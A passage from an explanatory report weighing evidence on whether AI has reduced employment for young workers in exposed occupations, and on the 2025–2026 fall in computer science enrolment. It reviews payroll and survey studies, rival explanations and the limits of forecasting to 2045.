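Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they haven't shown that AI caused the gap. At about the same time, interest rates began to rise (in March 2022), technology companies stopped hiring at their pandemic pace, and many office jobs had become partly remote. To test how much these changes matter, the researchers compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth while allowing for each explanation. The table shows how far employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell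 behind, in percentage points.

| Allowing for | Gap |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing else | 18 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 |
| Working from home | 15 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 |
| All three | 8 |

Interest rates make almost no difference here. Iscenko and Curto Millet had suggested them as an alternative explanation, which is reasonable because expensive borrowing discourages companies from expanding. But the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to be less exposed to AI. The test is imperfect because its measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so office jobs may have reacted differently in 2022.

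Adjusting for education makes a much bigger difference, halving the gap. After adjusting for all three factors, the gap is no longer statistically significant. If jobs for graduates are doing badly for a reason unrelated to AI, such as poor schooling during the pandemic, the smaller figure is closer to AI's effect. If they are doing badly because AI is good at what people learn from textbooks, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the researchers are trying to measure. They treat the two figures as the ends of a range.

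The overhiring explanation is strongest for programmers. In the Associated Press article *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills*, Hollingsworth and Forster (2026) put unemployment among recent computer science and computer engineering graduates at about 7.1% and attribute it partly to the huge number of students who enrolled during the boom. Advertisements for software jobs on the site Indeed peaked in early 2022, months before ChatGPT existed, so AI can't have caused the start of that decline.

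The end of a software boom is a weaker explanation for the decline in other occupations. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out computer jobs, their result hardly changed. Bank tellers, receptionists and bookkeeping clerks are also quite exposed to AI, and few of them owe their jobs to a software boom. The timing doesn't fit well either. Exposed occupations did unusually well in the pandemic, but by November 2022 they had returned to roughly their earlier position relative to other occupations. If the end of a boom explained the decline, it should have stopped then, but it has continued for more than three years since.

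Working from home is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements and found that it accounts for much of the link between AI exposure and weak hiring of juniors. The Stanford researchers followed that method as closely as payroll records allowed and still found a link with AI, so the results may differ because the data were different.

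To my mind—

and the researchers raise the problem themselves—the biggest weakness of the payroll study is that national surveys show a much smaller gap. From 2022 to 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell behind by about 13 points in the ADP records but by only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and that 2-point gap could be due to chance. ADP's records overrepresent large firms and exposed occupations. On the other side, Tucker found a pattern like the Stanford one in government administrative data.

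### The latest evidence on graduates

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for an effect on recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, when they thought AI might be common enough at work for an effect to show up. They used the Current Population Survey, the source of the official US unemployment rate. Recent graduates' unemployment rate in June, July and August did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it didn't rise significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't officially unemployed added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

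This doesn't necessarily contradict the payroll study. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but now works in a shop isn't unemployed, but is still missing from the exposed occupations. The survey also includes few recent graduates in any one month, so it could miss a modest rise in unemployment. Fairlie and Wu did find some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was linked to how easily people can do an occupation's work remotely, which fits Lambert and Schindler's explanation.

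Graduates are more certain than the economists that AI is making it harder to find work, as the title of NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) suggests. One engineering graduate told NPR that some 450 applications had led to about 19 interviews and no offers. But an applicant can't tell whether an employer used software instead, hired an older worker or left the job unfilled.

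Teens who expect AI to create work also have some reason for optimism. Hollingsworth and Forster describe a computer science graduate who applied for hundreds of jobs without success until a civil engineering firm wanted someone to promote AI to its staff. Colleges told them that most graduates do find jobs eventually, increasingly at smaller businesses that need help working out how to use AI.

Economists broadly agree that AI hasn't caused mass unemployment, but they disagree about how much worse young people are doing in occupations exposed to AI, and why. AI has probably reduced hiring in some of those occupations, though the size of the effect is still unknown.

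### Fewer computer science students

Some young people seem to have changed their plans already. The National Student Clearinghouse's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026), published on 29 October, found that enrolment in computer and information science had fallen in a year by 12.4% at four-year colleges, 12.3% at two-year colleges and 10.4% among graduate students. Total enrolment hardly changed. Enrolment in health subjects grew at all three levels, including by 6.2% at four-year colleges.

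It was the second year of steep decline. National Student Clearinghouse's *The Changing Landscape of Postsecondary Education* (2026) reports that undergraduate enrollment at four-year colleges had fallen by 8.1% in autumn 2025, to about 606,000, after a decade of rapid growth. A further 12.4% drop would mean about 75,000 fewer students, although the new figures are preliminary.

These totals include students who chose the subject years ago. For the total to fall by an eighth in one year, the number of new students must have fallen by a much larger share, unless many existing students switched or dropped out. Many of the 17-year-olds in Pew's survey will have reached college age by autumn 2026, so some of them may be among those who chose another subject.

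Nobody has established why. *As Headwinds Abound, College Enrollment Ticked Up This Fall* (November 2025) notes that the Clearinghouse's data doesn't show the reason and that enrollment in the subject has risen and fallen before. Michigan Public (2026) reports that fewer international students are coming, which affects master's degrees most. It also reports that Matthew Holsapple, the Clearinghouse's research director, sees the rise of AI as another influence. Layoffs at technology companies would put students off even if AI didn't cause them. Some students may also have moved to newer AI degrees that colleges classify differently.

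Even if fear of AI is the main reason enrolment fell, the fall reflects what students expect and doesn't show whether they are right. It may even help the students who stay, because they will compete with fewer classmates for jobs when they graduate.

### Three and a half years of evidence, a 20-year forecast

Research so far shows that AI does not always harm learning, since several trials found gains, but also that students do not always learn more when it improves their work. AI had not put large numbers of Americans out of work by mid-2026. Since ChatGPT came out, researchers have identified ways in which both fears could come true.

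However, today's trends can't simply be extended to 2045. The shortfall in young people's exposed jobs grew by four percentage points in the 11 months to June 2026. At that rate it would pass 100% in early 2045, which is impossible. The trend has to change at some point, and three and a half years of data is too little to tell whether the shortfall will level off at 25%, reach 80% or reverse. Brynjolfsson and colleagues make no prediction. They point out that employment and real wages kept rising through earlier waves of technology, but that each wave was different.

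The trials on learning are shorter still. Some lasted a single session and few lasted longer than a school year. Walker and colleagues found no evidence on whether gains last, and it is also unclear whether any harm does. The technology is also changing faster than researchers can test it. The Turkish students used GPT-4, and the English students used an even older model. A better chatbot could be a better tutor, but it could also make students see even less point in doing the work themselves.

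The oldest teens in Pew's survey will turn 22 in about 2030 and the youngest in about 2034. Almost all of the 22- to 25-year-olds in the payroll records had left school before ChatGPT came out, so they learned to write and calculate without it. Researchers haven't yet seen how people who had a chatbot throughout their teens do when they look for their first jobs. If some of them have learned less because of AI, and employers want only beginners who can do what AI can't, weaker thinking could make it harder for them to find work.
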